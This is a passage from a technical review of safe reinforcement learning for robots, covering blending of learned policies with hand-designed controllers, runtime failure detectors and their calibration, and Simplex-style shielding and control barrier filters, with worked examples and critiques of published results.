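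Rana and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a distribution with several peaks, which would keep left and right as separate options. The robot would also have to stick to one of them, because if it picked a new side at random a hundred times a second, it would still go roughly straight. In the 2020 paper, they suggested handing control to the prior whenever the two controllers totally disagree. That would work in the pillar example, but it would bring back the abrupt switches that blending was meant to avoid.

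A similar problem can arise between speed and steering, because the method fuses them separately. Suppose the policy outputs a fast left turn and the prior outputs a slow right turn, and the ten policies agree on speed but not direction. The robot then takes most of its speed from the policy and most of its steering from the prior, whose turn may be safe only at low speed.

### Learning with the blend in control

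In the first experiments, Rana and colleagues trained in simulation on the navigation task and on a second task, in which an arm with seven joints must reach a target while keeping its *manipulability* high. Manipulability measures how easily the arm can move its hand in any direction from its current pose. It is √det(JJᵀ), where J is the matrix that converts joint speeds into hand speeds, and it falls to zero in poses where the hand cannot move in at least one direction. The prior for this task moves the hand straight to the target and ignores manipulability.

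The table shows each method's greatest improvement over the prior during training.

| Method | Navigation | Arm reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Controller Fusion | 116% | 282% |
| Multiplicative Controller Fusion | 109% | 229% |
| Residual reinforcement learning | 95% | 110% |
| Cheng and colleagues' weighted average | 42% | did not learn |
| Penalty for straying from the prior | 21% | did not learn |

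The three leading methods perform fairly similarly in navigation, and Bayesian Controller Fusion has a clear advantage only in the reaching task. Rana and colleagues suggest that it is hard to produce the right behaviour by correcting a prior that is far from optimal.

A smaller experiment, with one start and one goal, recorded where the robot went and what it hit. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot hardly got beyond a third of the arena. Bayesian Controller Fusion finished training without a collision, while every other method that used the prior had several. The methods that kept the robot closest to the prior had fewer collisions than the rest but ended with worse policies. When Rana and colleagues moved a trained robot to a new arena, the ten policies disagreed more, the prior regained most of the control, and the policies gradually took over again as they learned. This is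 the intended behavior, but a single arena with a fixed route is not enough to establish a collision rate.

### Simulated arenas and two office routes

For the deployment tests, Rana and colleagues scored each simulated trip 0 if it failed and, if it succeeded, the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. The real robot drove one route through a cluttered laboratory with people walking about, and another along narrow corridors. A run failed at the first collision. The table includes move_base, a widely used navigation program that they had tuned for their robot.

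| Controller | Score, training arenas | Score, unseen arena | Office route 1 | Office route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.299 | 0.273 | 274 s | 277 s |
| Policy alone | 0.958 | 0.780 | collision | collision |
| Fusion | 0.958 | 0.909 | 135 s | 117 s |
| move_base | not tested | not tested | 263 s | 258 s |

Blending did not reduce the policy's score in the training arenas, and it recovered most of the points the policy lost in the unseen arena. The score combines success with path length, so it does not distinguish collisions from timeouts among the remaining failures.

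On the real robot, the fused controller took 51% less time than the prior alone on the first route and 58% less on the second. The pattern of disagreement supports Rana and colleagues' explanation. At the place where the policy alone had crashed, the ten policies disagreed more than elsewhere, and the fused command moved towards the prior's. Where the policies agreed, the robot followed them and avoided the prior's side-to-side swings.

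These results cover only two routes, and with two successes in two attempts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 78%. The prior also completed both routes, so fusion made the robot faster but did not improve its success rate.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the published distances and times for fusion imply average speeds of 0.31 and 0.26 metres per second, although Rana and colleagues say that they limited the robot to 0.25. Errors in the robot's estimate of its position could have inflated the distances, or one of the figures could be wrong.

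The prior's simulated score was also unusually low. The prior averaged 462 of the 500 steps allowed in the training arenas, so it must have run out of time on many trips. In 2020, Rana and colleagues reported scores of 0.793 in training arenas and 0.666 in an unseen one for a prior of the same type. With that stronger prior, fusion scored 0.965 and 0.728, a much smaller gain. Fusion also saved less time on two similar office routes, cutting the first from 271 to 184 seconds and the second from 148 to 131. On the first route, move_base was faster than fusion, at 154 seconds. The policy alone again failed on both.

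The comparison with the policy alone has two weaknesses. First, the two papers describe its training differently. The longer paper on Bayesian Controller Fusion describes a policy trained with the blend, while the shorter 2021 paper gives the same real-robot results and describes ordinary reinforcement learning. A policy trained with the blend may have had little practice at getting out of trouble on its own. Second, neither paper reports a test of the ten policies' average command without the hand-designed controller. Averaging ten networks can smooth out erratic commands, so some of the improvement may have come from the averaging rather than from that controller.

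### Reaching with a real arm

The reaching experiment gives stronger evidence because it includes more attempts. Rana and colleagues trained the policies in simulation on targets from one side of the arm's workspace, then tested a real Franka Emika Panda arm on random targets from the whole workspace.

| Controller | Success rate | Average manipulability |
|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 98.2% | 0.0629 |
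| Policy alone | 78.6% | 0.0803 |
| Fusion | 98.2% | 0.0836 |

The percentages are consistent with 55, 44 and 55 successes in 56 attempts each. If each controller did make 56 attempts, the gap between the policy and the fused controller is too large to attribute to chance, but a controller that failed once in 56 attempts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

Used alone, the policy failed in potentially damaging ways on targets outside its training region. The arm often hit itself or moved erratically, and in simulation it repeatedly hit the countertop or reached its joint limits. The fused controller followed the prior closely on those targets, which kept the arm safe but lost much of the gain in manipulability.

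As in the office, fusion improved performance over the prior and left the success rate unchanged. Manipulability rose by a third. On this evidence, an engineer who cares only about avoiding failures has no reason to add the policy. The case for fusion is that it keeps most of the policy's advantages without its extra failures.

However, the disagreement signal was also high at the start of many reaches, even to familiar targets, and fell once the arm began to move. Rana and colleagues suggest that the arm could take several good paths from its starting pose and that the policies selected different ones. In that case, the signal would be high when there were several good options as well as when the policies lacked experience.

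### Weaker priors and different floors

Rana and colleagues repeated the simulated navigation training with three priors. The policy learned fastest and most consistently with the potential field. With the feedback rule that cannot avoid obstacles, the policy eventually did much better than the rule itself. With a prior that issued random commands, the policy did not learn within the time allowed.

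A prior controller can be poor at the task and still help training, because it only has to bring the robot near some reward. But when the policies disagree, the blend moves towards the prior's command even if that command is unsafe.

They also varied the floor σ_d and found that values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, on a scale where commands run from −1 to 1. With a much smaller floor, the policy failed to learn. Nearly all the recorded actions came from the prior, so the policy had little data on the results of its own actions and tended to overestimate them. With a floor above 1, the policy always seemed more certain than the prior, and the robot explored as if it had no prior.

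The range that works best for learning gives fairly weak protection. When σ_π is 1, the prior's weight is 80% with a floor of 0.5 but only 50% with a floor of 1. Rana and colleagues suggest that a designer could lower the floor after training to make the robot more cautious, though they did not test this. With σ_ψ at 0.2, the prior's weight at σ_π = 1 would rise to 96%, but the robot would also be slower in familiar states. In the earlier example, the fused command at σ_π = 0.1 would drop from 0.76 to 0.60.

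The paper lists other limits. Both tasks involve moving through free space, with no pushing, grasping or polishing. The method accepts only one prior, so it cannot combine, say, a controller for corridors with another for doorways. At the start of training, all ten untrained networks produce outputs close to zero, and this agreement gives the policy too much weight when it is least competent. Their outputs diverged after a few updates, but a robot that trains in the real world could crash before then.

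### Tests on a racing car and a polishing arm

Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, tested Bayesian Controller Fusion independently on a simulated racing car. The prior followed the centre of the track and never failed, but it was slow. The car drove best with σ_ψ set to 6, far above the range that worked for navigation. At that setting, the prior would have less than 3% of the weight if the policies' standard deviation were 1. The car left the track many times during training, as one would expect with so little guidance. The racing car was rewarded for speed at every step, so a policy could learn without much help, whereas the office robot earned nothing until it reached its goal. A value of σ_ψ that works for one task may therefore remove the prior's protection in another.

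Cramer and colleagues' main objection to Bayesian Controller Fusion is that the policy learns from the recorded fused command as if that command were its own. They illustrate the problem with a pole balanced on a cart and a prior that always pushes left. When the pole is upright, the best total force is zero, so a policy trained on fused commands learns to output zero. The blend then adds the prior's push, and the pole falls. In their method, CHEQ, the policy receives the current blending weight as an input and learns from its own command, so it can learn to push right and cancel the prior.

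CHEQ sets the weight by the disagreement among five *critics*, networks that predict future reward. One version finished 97 of 100 runs on unseen tracks and another finished 95. The prior alone finished every run but drove much more slowly. In the failed runs, the critics disagreed and control shifted to the prior, but the prior could not keep the car on the track.

The prior's perfect record came from states that it had reached by itself. Its target speed never exceeds 8 metres per second, and a faster policy can take the car into a bend too fast for the prior to recover. Blending can therefore be less reliable than the prior alone, even when the uncertainty estimate works, because control can shift towards the prior after the car is already in such a state. CHEQ also kept at least 20% of the weight on the policy in these tests, so the prior never had full control.

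In *CHEQ-ing the Box*, Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025) extended this kind of blending beyond free-space motion by training a real arm to polish a curved workpiece. The arm learned to polish well in eight hours, with five failures. In simulation, the method failed 56 times, compared with more than 6,000 times for ordinary reinforcement learning without safety limits.

On the real arm, the weight at first jumped between steps and made the polishing tool chatter, so blending produced the same kind of rough control that Rana and colleagues had hoped to avoid. Cramer and colleagues smoothed the weight by averaging the uncertainty over ten steps. The trained policy's final weight was only about 0.2, which was enough for good polishing on this task.

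The paper states that the method has no theoretical safety guarantee. Separate limits on the tool's position, angle, speed and force ended an attempt as soon as the arm crossed any of them, and all five failures happened this way.

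## Detecting when the learned policy should not be trusted

Blending leaves the task policy some influence in every state. To take control away from the policy altogether, a robot needs a *detector*, a program that estimates during operation whether the policy is still reliable. At each time step, the detector receives inputs such as the current state, the proposed command and recent sensor readings. It computes a score from them and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

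A detector can miss a danger or raise a false alarm that causes a needless intervention. Lowering the score threshold for an alarm reduces missed dangers but increases needless interventions, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both requires a score that better separates dangerous situations from safe ones.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an office robot makes 100,000 trips and 100 of them involve a real danger. Its detector raises an alarm on 95% of the dangerous trips and 5% of the safe ones. That produces 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.9% of the alarms are real. To make about half of them real, an engineer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% while still catching all 95 dangers.

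Whether 53 false alarms per real one is too many depends on how much time they waste and how serious the danger is. If each needless stop takes ten seconds, the robot loses about nine minutes for every danger it catches. That is worthwhile if the danger is a collision with a child, but not if it is a scuffed cabinet. People may also start to ignore a detector whose alarms are nearly always false. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of alarms for robot policies, adds that an alarm is useful only while an effective intervention is still available.

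False alarms are a bigger problem when a detector checks every time step. If it raises an alarm on 5% of normal steps, a robot that receives 100 commands a second gets five false alarms a second. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) therefore raises an alarm only after the score has stayed above the threshold for several consecutive frames. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur once in 8,000 steps. In practice a high score tends to persist, so the reduction in false alarms is smaller, and each extra frame required delays a real alarm.

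### Disagreement between networks

Bayesian Controller Fusion uses disagreement among ten policies to set a blending weight, and a detector can compare this kind of disagreement with a threshold. In one common version, several networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and command. The score is the standard deviation of their predictions, averaged over the state variables.

This score requires only the state and the proposed command, so it is available before the robot moves but can miss faults in the robot itself. If a wheel motor jams in a familiar corridor, the state and command still look normal, and the networks continue to agree until the robot ends up somewhere unusual because of the fault.

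Dropout, which takes less computation, runs one network several times with a random part switched off each time and measures the spread of the outputs. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *SeRO*, use this spread to estimate how far a robot has strayed from the states it learned in. But Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating every training example leaves the dropout spread unchanged. They call the result somewhat contrived, but it means the spread need not shrink as a robot gains experience.

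### How networks can agree and all be wrong

A laser scan taken through a glass door looks like thousands of training scans in which the way was clear. Every network in the ensemble was trained on those scans, so they all predict free space, and adding more networks does not help detect the error.

Networks can also agree on new inputs, because they share an architecture, a training method and most of their data. An ensemble never compares an input with the training set, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, so engineers have to test whether its members disagree on unfamiliar inputs. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that as groups of networks grew, the groups disagreed less with each other, even far from the training data, and detection of unfamiliar images got worse. A similar effect appeared in single networks as they got wider. In *Do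 Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), independently trained networks learned nearly the same function and kept agreeing under changed conditions while their errors grew. None of these three studies tested robot policies, so the size of the effect in robots is uncertain.

Osband and colleagues give a simple example in which a robot has never earned a reward and several networks learn to predict its future reward. Because all their training data are zeros, the networks may all predict zero everywhere, including in rooms the robot has never entered. The remedy is to add a *randomised prior function* (unrelated to a control prior) to each network. The prediction becomes f + p, where f is the original network and p, the prior function, is a second network with random weights. Training adjusts only f.

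In a state the robot has practised, where the reward is zero, p might be 0.4 for one member and −0.3 for another. Training then moves f to −0.4 and 0.3, so both predictions, p + f, are zero. In a room the robot has not visited, p might be −0.2 and 0.5, and there are no data to train f to cancel it. If f is −0.1 and 0.1 there, the predictions are −0.3 and 0.6, and the members visibly disagree.

Osband and colleagues prove that the method matches exact Bayesian inference for linear models with Gaussian noise. The proof does not extend to deep networks, where f may cancel p in unvisited states as well. They designed the method to draw a learning agent towards novelty, and a detector would use the same signal for the opposite purpose. The method does not help with the glass door, because that scan is not new.

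### Surprise at the observed transition

A detector can also wait for the next state and compare it with a prediction. Suppose the office robot tries to brake at 1 metre per second squared, with 100 steps a second. A model trained on dry floors predicts that the speed will fall by 0.01 metres per second at each step, but on a wet floor it falls by only 0.004. If normal prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.002, the gap of 0.006 is three standard deviations, so a few steps are enough to suspect that conditions differ from those in training.

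This signal responds to slipping wheels, jammed motors and failing sensors, including some faults that don't make the members of an ensemble disagree. It misses dangers that develop predictably. As the robot approaches the glass door, the wall behind it gets closer at exactly the expected rate, so the signal doesn't respond until the robot hits the door. The signal is also available only after the robot has acted.

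*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The main comparison used four faults: noisy sensors, sensor dropouts, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. The table shows four of the detectors. AUROC is the chance that a faulty step scores higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

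| Signal | AUROC | False alarms per normal step, at 95% detection | Delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Prediction error, one network | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| Prediction error, ensemble (PEDM) | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Transition likelihood (ACTI) | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |

The delays come from a different threshold, which raises alarms on about 5% of normal steps. ACTI converts prediction errors into likelihoods, compares them with the usual value at that point in a run, and averages the result over 20 steps. It also compares each transition with its reverse, but a version without the reverse model had a similar AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend that version.

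On a robot that makes ten decisions a second, a delay of 11 steps is 1.1 seconds. At 1 metre per second, the robot covers 1.1 metres in that time, more than twice the half metre it needs to stop. Averaging the score over fewer steps reduces the delay but makes the score noisier. For medium-severity faults, averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and its delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

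The faults in the main comparison began abruptly, and three of the four were made by altering recorded readings after the run. Subtler faults were harder to detect. In a simulated lunar lander, ACTI's AUROC was 0.724 for a gradual change in the dynamics and about 0.68 for delayed observations, which look normal individually.

Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of testing detectors, which compares faulty steps late in a run with normal steps early on. Detector scores tend to drift during a run even when nothing is wrong, so this kind of test counts drift as fault detection. Eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find faults in runs that had none. The results in the table avoid this problem by comparing each faulty step with the same moment in a fault-free copy of the run.

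### Conformal calibration

Engineers often set the threshold from successful runs alone, using *conformal calibration*. They record N successful runs, take the highest score in each, and sort these N scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 runs and an α of 0.05. The position is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score across all 19 runs.

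If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it ranks first, and so triggers a false alarm, is therefore 1 in 20. This rate holds whatever the shape of the score's distribution, and for a poor score as well as a good one.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over many possible sets of 19 runs. For one particular set, the chance that the true rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. Guaranteeing a stricter rate of 0.1%, at which half the office robot's alarms would be real, takes at least 999 successful runs.

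The main assumption is *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the calibration runs and the new run carries no information. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that wear, sensor drift or changed surroundings can break this assumption. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that it holds only approximately when a robot attempts new tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds altered examples to both training and calibration, and reports better failure detection under changed conditions. This should help most when the changes resemble the alterations.

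Even when the assumption holds, calibration on successful runs limits only how often the fallback controller intervenes needlessly. The data contain no examples of danger, so calibration can't limit how often the detector misses one. A detector that returned random numbers would satisfy the same 5% guarantee.

### A claimed guarantee on detection

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim the stronger guarantee. They train five networks to compress and reconstruct the next state, given the current one. Unusual transitions tend to produce large reconstruction errors, and the detector raises an alarm when all five errors exceed a threshold. To guarantee a detection rate of 1 − δ, they set the threshold at the δ-quantile of the calibration errors.

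The calibration errors all come from the training environment. With δ at 0.05, about 95% of normal errors exceed the threshold. If unfamiliar transitions always tended to produce larger errors than normal ones, at least 95% of them would exceed it too, and the guarantee would hold for a single network. But nothing in the calibration data supports that assumption, and requiring all five networks to exceed the threshold weakens the guarantee. If the five networks have similar error distributions, between 77% and 95% of normal transitions would also trigger an alarm, depending on how strongly the networks' errors are correlated. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate.

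The detector was tested in four simulated environments, with 2,000 episodes in each. Half the episodes were unchanged, a quarter had randomly disturbed actions, and a quarter had altered physics, such as different gravity. The detector's overall AUROC ranged from 0.759 to 0.875, compared with 0.648 to 0.799 for PEDM. These scores support reconstruction error as a signal, but they do not test the guarantee, because AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold and the paper gives no measured detection rate for a chosen δ.

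### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A *world model* is a network that predicts what happens next, often from camera images. It compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers and predicts how a command will change that list. A robot can use the model to examine the consequences of a command before carrying it out. But the model returns a prediction for any command, however unfamiliar. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy show a simulated car driving into a forbidden region that was missing from the training data, while the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

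The predicted state looked familiar, so checking it alone would not have revealed the error. Seo and colleagues check the current state and the command together. They train five extra networks, each of which predicts the next state as a bell curve, and score the step as

D = H(average of the five curves) − average of the five values of H,

where H is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a curve is. The subtraction separates lack of knowledge from ordinary noise. Take just two networks whose predictions are 4 units apart. If each curve has a standard deviation of 1, D is 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69. If each has a standard deviation of 10, the curves almost coincide and D is 0.02. The variance of the two means would be the same in both cases.

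The safety filter treats any prediction with D above a threshold as a failure, just as it treats a fallen tower. By practising inside the world model, it learns which states lead to either kind of failure and which actions avoid both, so it can intervene several steps before the robot reaches an unfamiliar state.

In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the task policy failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with a filter for known failures only, and 20% with the full filter. The full filter overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the known-failures filter, and the share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. A version that did not separate out the noise failed slightly less often, at 18%, but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

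The real-robot test used the game Jenga, in which a player pulls a block from a tower without toppling it. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 720 attempts, 90 of them failures. They used another 30 to set the threshold so that a new attempt under the same conditions has at least a 90% chance of scoring below it on at least 90% of steps. They then replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had each brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of trials with the full filter and in 82% with the filter that covered only known failures.

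This is strong evidence that the uncertainty score helps, although 4 falls in 50 trials is compatible with a true fall rate of about 19%. But every replayed sequence was dangerous, so the test could not measure needless interventions, and a filter that always froze the arm would have scored perfectly. The block layout also stayed the same throughout.

The method can miss the world model's errors in situations that resemble the training data. The five extra networks are also separate from the world model, so their predictions can agree even when the world model is wrong. Accounting for uncertainty helps less as the training data cover more failures. In the car simulation, with 50 random training runs added to 1,000 expert ones, the filter classified states with a balanced accuracy of 93%, compared with 84% when it ignored uncertainty. With 500 random runs, both versions reached 97%.

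### Tightening a filter when confidence is low

A score can also adjust a safety filter continuously, without triggering an alarm. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tried this in October 2026 on a simulated racing car. A network trained to reconstruct the policy's laser scans provides the confidence score, which falls as the reconstruction error rises. The filter calculates the clearance h that the car would keep if it performed the best of three braking manoeuvres, and requires

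h(next step) − h(now) ≥ −γ h(now).

The clearance can therefore shrink by at most a fraction γ per step. γ is 0.55 at full confidence and 0.08 at zero confidence, so a clearance of 1 metre can shrink by up to 55 centimetres in one step at full confidence and up to 8 centimetres at zero confidence.

Borquez and Fisac hypothesize that this filter is as fast as the permissive setting where the filter's assumptions hold, and as safe as the strict setting where they fail. For this to be true, the policy must be more likely to act unsafely when its confidence is low, and its confidence must be low wherever the filter's model is wrong.

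The tests used three tracks with sharper corners than those in the policy's training. The filter was set for a friction coefficient of 1.05 throughout, but in half the tests the actual friction was lowered to 0.6. Each setting ran for 60 laps.

| Filter | Crashes, normal friction | Lap time | Crashes, low friction | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none finished |
| Strict (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
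| Permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The outcomes fit the hypothesis, but they only weakly test its second condition. The confidence score comes from laser scans, which contain no information about friction. Borquez and Fisac explain that confidence fell at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and that low friction made the filter's model wrong at those same corners. An oil patch on a familiar, gentle bend would leave confidence high and the filter permissive. A test with low friction only on familiar bends would show whether confidence falls when the model is wrong or only when the shape is unfamiliar.

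The gain was also small. The strict filter had no crashes either, so the benefit of adjusting γ was faster laps, by 1.2 seconds at normal friction and half a second at low friction. Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary.

### Unfamiliar states and dangerous states

Most of these detectors measure unfamiliarity, and many unfamiliar states are harmless. When Seo and colleagues changed the colour of the target block in the Jenga tower, the world model still worked and its uncertainty stayed below the threshold. A cruder detector that compared images would probably have raised an alarm.

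An unfamiliar state can also make the policy fail without endangering anyone. Kim, Cho and colleagues started four simulated robots in poses that had not occurred in training, and the average score of one four-legged robot fell from 5,555 to about 1. A robot lying on its back with its legs moving has failed to walk, but whether it is dangerous depends on who is nearby.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reduces false alarms by requiring two signals together: an unfamiliar observation and high uncertainty about the action. This combination still predicted 91% of failures. Raising the alarm on either signal gives earlier warnings and misses fewer failures but causes more false alarms. The paper suggests this option for robots that could injure people.

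Novelty detection can miss dangerous states that were common in training. A policy that crashed thousands of times in simulation was trained on many states in which the robot was too close to a wall to stop. An ensemble's predictions may agree in such a state, and the next transition is easy to predict, so detecting the danger requires calculating the robot's stopping distance.

In the block-pulling simulation, checking for both known failures and unfamiliar situations worked better than checking for either alone. The policy failed 28% of the time with a filter trained only on successful attempts, which treated every failure as unfamiliar. It failed 30% of the time with a filter for known failures, and 20% with a filter that covered both. The success-only filter had half as much training data, which may account for part of the difference.

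## Handing over control while a safe way out remains

A monitor can protect a robot that is in a familiar state but close to a wall. It predicts whether the fallback controller could still stop the robot safely, and takes control away from the task policy while a safe stop is still possible.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea comes from factory software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to let plants upgrade their control programs without shutting down. They describe a plant that never installed a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the code had halted production and cost thousands of dollars. The standard protection against computer failures is to run copies of a program on several machines and take a majority vote, but this does not help with upgrades. If one machine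 in three runs the new program, the other two outvote it, and if two run it, their output wins even when the new program has a bug.

The Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues pairs a new, unverified controller with a simple one that engineers already trust. The two can issue different commands as long as both meet the same safety requirements. A monitor gives control to the trusted controller when the new one risks breaking those requirements. In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues let audiences rewrite the running program that balanced an inverted pendulum and insert any bug they liked. They report that the changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a step in semiconductor manufacturing.

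Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. A computer can run a fast, unverified program, check in one pass that the list is in order, and run a slow, verified program if it is not. A steering command can't be checked for correctness this way, but a monitor can predict the state it leads to and reject the command if the trusted controller could not handle that state. Sha's working example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses control laws from the older 747. The more complex normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

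The Simplex design applies directly to learned policies, since nobody can verify them either. Zheng and colleagues propose Simplex as the runtime safety layer for machines that use large vision and language models.

### Why the rule keeps the robot safe

At each check, the monitor permits the task policy's next action only if the fallback could still bring the robot safely to rest afterwards. Otherwise the fallback controls the robot until the next check.

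A proof by induction shows that this keeps the robot in the recoverable set. Assume that the robot is in a recoverable state at one check. If the monitor permits the task policy's action, the next state is recoverable, because the monitor has just tested that. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback acts for one step. Because the current state is recoverable, the fallback's path from it stays inside the safe set and ends at rest. The next state lies on that path and can follow the rest of it, so it is recoverable too. A robot that starts in a recoverable state therefore never leaves the recoverable set, and every state in that set is safe.

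The monitor also has to check the whole motion between checks, not only its end point. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and checks every 0.1 seconds travels 20 centimetres between checks, so a calculation that used only the end points could miss a collision with a table leg.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives this proof for learned policies. The proof holds for any task policy, even one that issues random commands. It assumes that the model predicts the robot's motion correctly and that the obstacles' positions are known. The robot must start in a recoverable state, the fallback must keep it safe once it has come to rest, and the computer must finish each check in time.

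### A wall 1.5 metres away

A robot is driving at 2 metres per second towards a wall 1.5 metres away, and its task policy keeps commanding full speed. The fallback brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds.

| Distance at the check | Distance after one more step at full speed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.3 m | continue |
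| 1.3 m | 1.1 m | continue |
| 1.1 m | 0.9 m | brake |

The robot starts braking at 1.1 metres and stops with 0.1 metres to spare.

If the floor is dusty and the brakes deliver only 1.6 metres per second squared, stopping takes 1.25 metres. The monitor still uses the old figure and starts braking 1.1 metres from the wall, so the robot hits it at √(2² − 2 × 1.6 × 1.1) ≈ 0.69 metres per second. The fallback no longer guarantees that the robot will avoid a collision, but it still limits the harm, because the robot hits with only 12% of the energy it would have had at full speed.

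A monitor set for a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² from the start would allow one step, brake 1.3 metres from the wall and stop the robot 5 centimetres from it. On a clean floor, the same setting would stop the robot 30 centimetres away. Designers can therefore protect the guarantee by assuming weak brakes, but the robot must then stay further from obstacles.

The guarantee also fails if the other premises are false. If the robot starts 0.8 metres from the wall at full speed, it hits at 0.89 metres per second whatever the monitor does. If the computer delivers its last decision 0.1 seconds late, braking begins at 0.9 metres and the robot hits at 0.63 metres per second. Bastani sets a time limit on calculations and treats an unfinished check as a refusal. This is safe because the robot is already in a recoverable state, so the fallback can take over without further calculation. Finally, a robot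 that stops on a ramp and then releases its brakes has not reached a safe resting state.

### One switching time or many

Bastani's method, Model Predictive Shielding, and a later method called gatekeeper both simulate the same kind of path. The robot follows the task policy for a time s and then the fallback. Write Valid(x, s) if this path, starting from state x, stays in the safe set throughout and ends in the resting region. With Δ for the time between checks, Model Predictive Shielding uses

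the task policy if Valid(x, Δ), and otherwise the fallback.

In the fallback that Bastani tested, a recovery policy brings the robot towards rest and a simple feedback controller keeps it there. The recovery policy can be a neural network, because the monitor simulates the path the robot would take under it before relying on it. A poor recovery policy therefore makes the recoverable set smaller but doesn't make the robot less safe. Only the behaviour at rest needs a proof in advance.

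Bastani tried this on a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. The task policy had trained on 200-step runs. On runs of that length, it was safe without a shield and travelled further than the shielded version. On 1,000-step runs, almost every state the unshielded policy visited was unsafe, while the shielded policy stayed safe throughout. A version without the recovery policy was also safe but hardly moved, because it could never leave the resting region. The proof of safe behaviour at rest requires polynomial equations of motion. Bastani had to approximate the cart's equations with polynomials, so the guarantee did not strictly apply in this experiment.

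Gatekeeper treats the switching time as something to choose. It searches for

s* = the largest s between 0 and H for which Valid(x, s) holds,

and uses the task policy if s* is above zero. H is the longest stretch of task-policy control that it considers. As Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, describe it, the robot commits to a valid path and follows it until a later check produces a new one. If no new path is valid, the robot stays on the old one, which already ends in a safe resting place. The calculation covers only a few seconds, but the result holds indefinitely because the fallback keeps the robot in the resting region once it gets there.

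Searching over one number also takes little computation. In a simulation of aircraft flying in formation around several danger zones, Agrawal and Panagou computed nearly optimal paths in 1% of the time a general-purpose solver took. They can also bound the performance lost by switching. If a designer scores each moment by how far the robot departs from its task plan, the score is zero until the switch. The chosen path can therefore be worse than the best possible safe path by at most the score that accumulates after the switch. If every moment off the plan adds the same amount to the score, switching as late as possible gives the lowest score.

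Kim and colleagues prove that Model Predictive Shielding is a special case of gatekeeper. Both use the same validity test, but shielding tries only s = Δ, while gatekeeper also tries later values. Gatekeeper therefore accepts every action that shielding accepts, as long as H is at least Δ. The two behave almost identically if H equals Δ or if the search skips most of the later values.

### The smallest correction to an action

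Shielding and gatekeeper both choose between two controllers. A *control barrier function* allows a filter to adjust the task policy's command by just enough to keep the robot safe. The function h gives each state a margin, which is positive inside the permitted region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter requires

ḣ + αh ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant. If α is 2 per second, a margin of 1 metre may shrink at up to 2 metres per second and a margin of 0.1 metres at up to 0.2. The robot has to approach the edge more and more slowly, so it never crosses it. Borquez and Fisac's racing-car filter applied the same rule in discrete steps.

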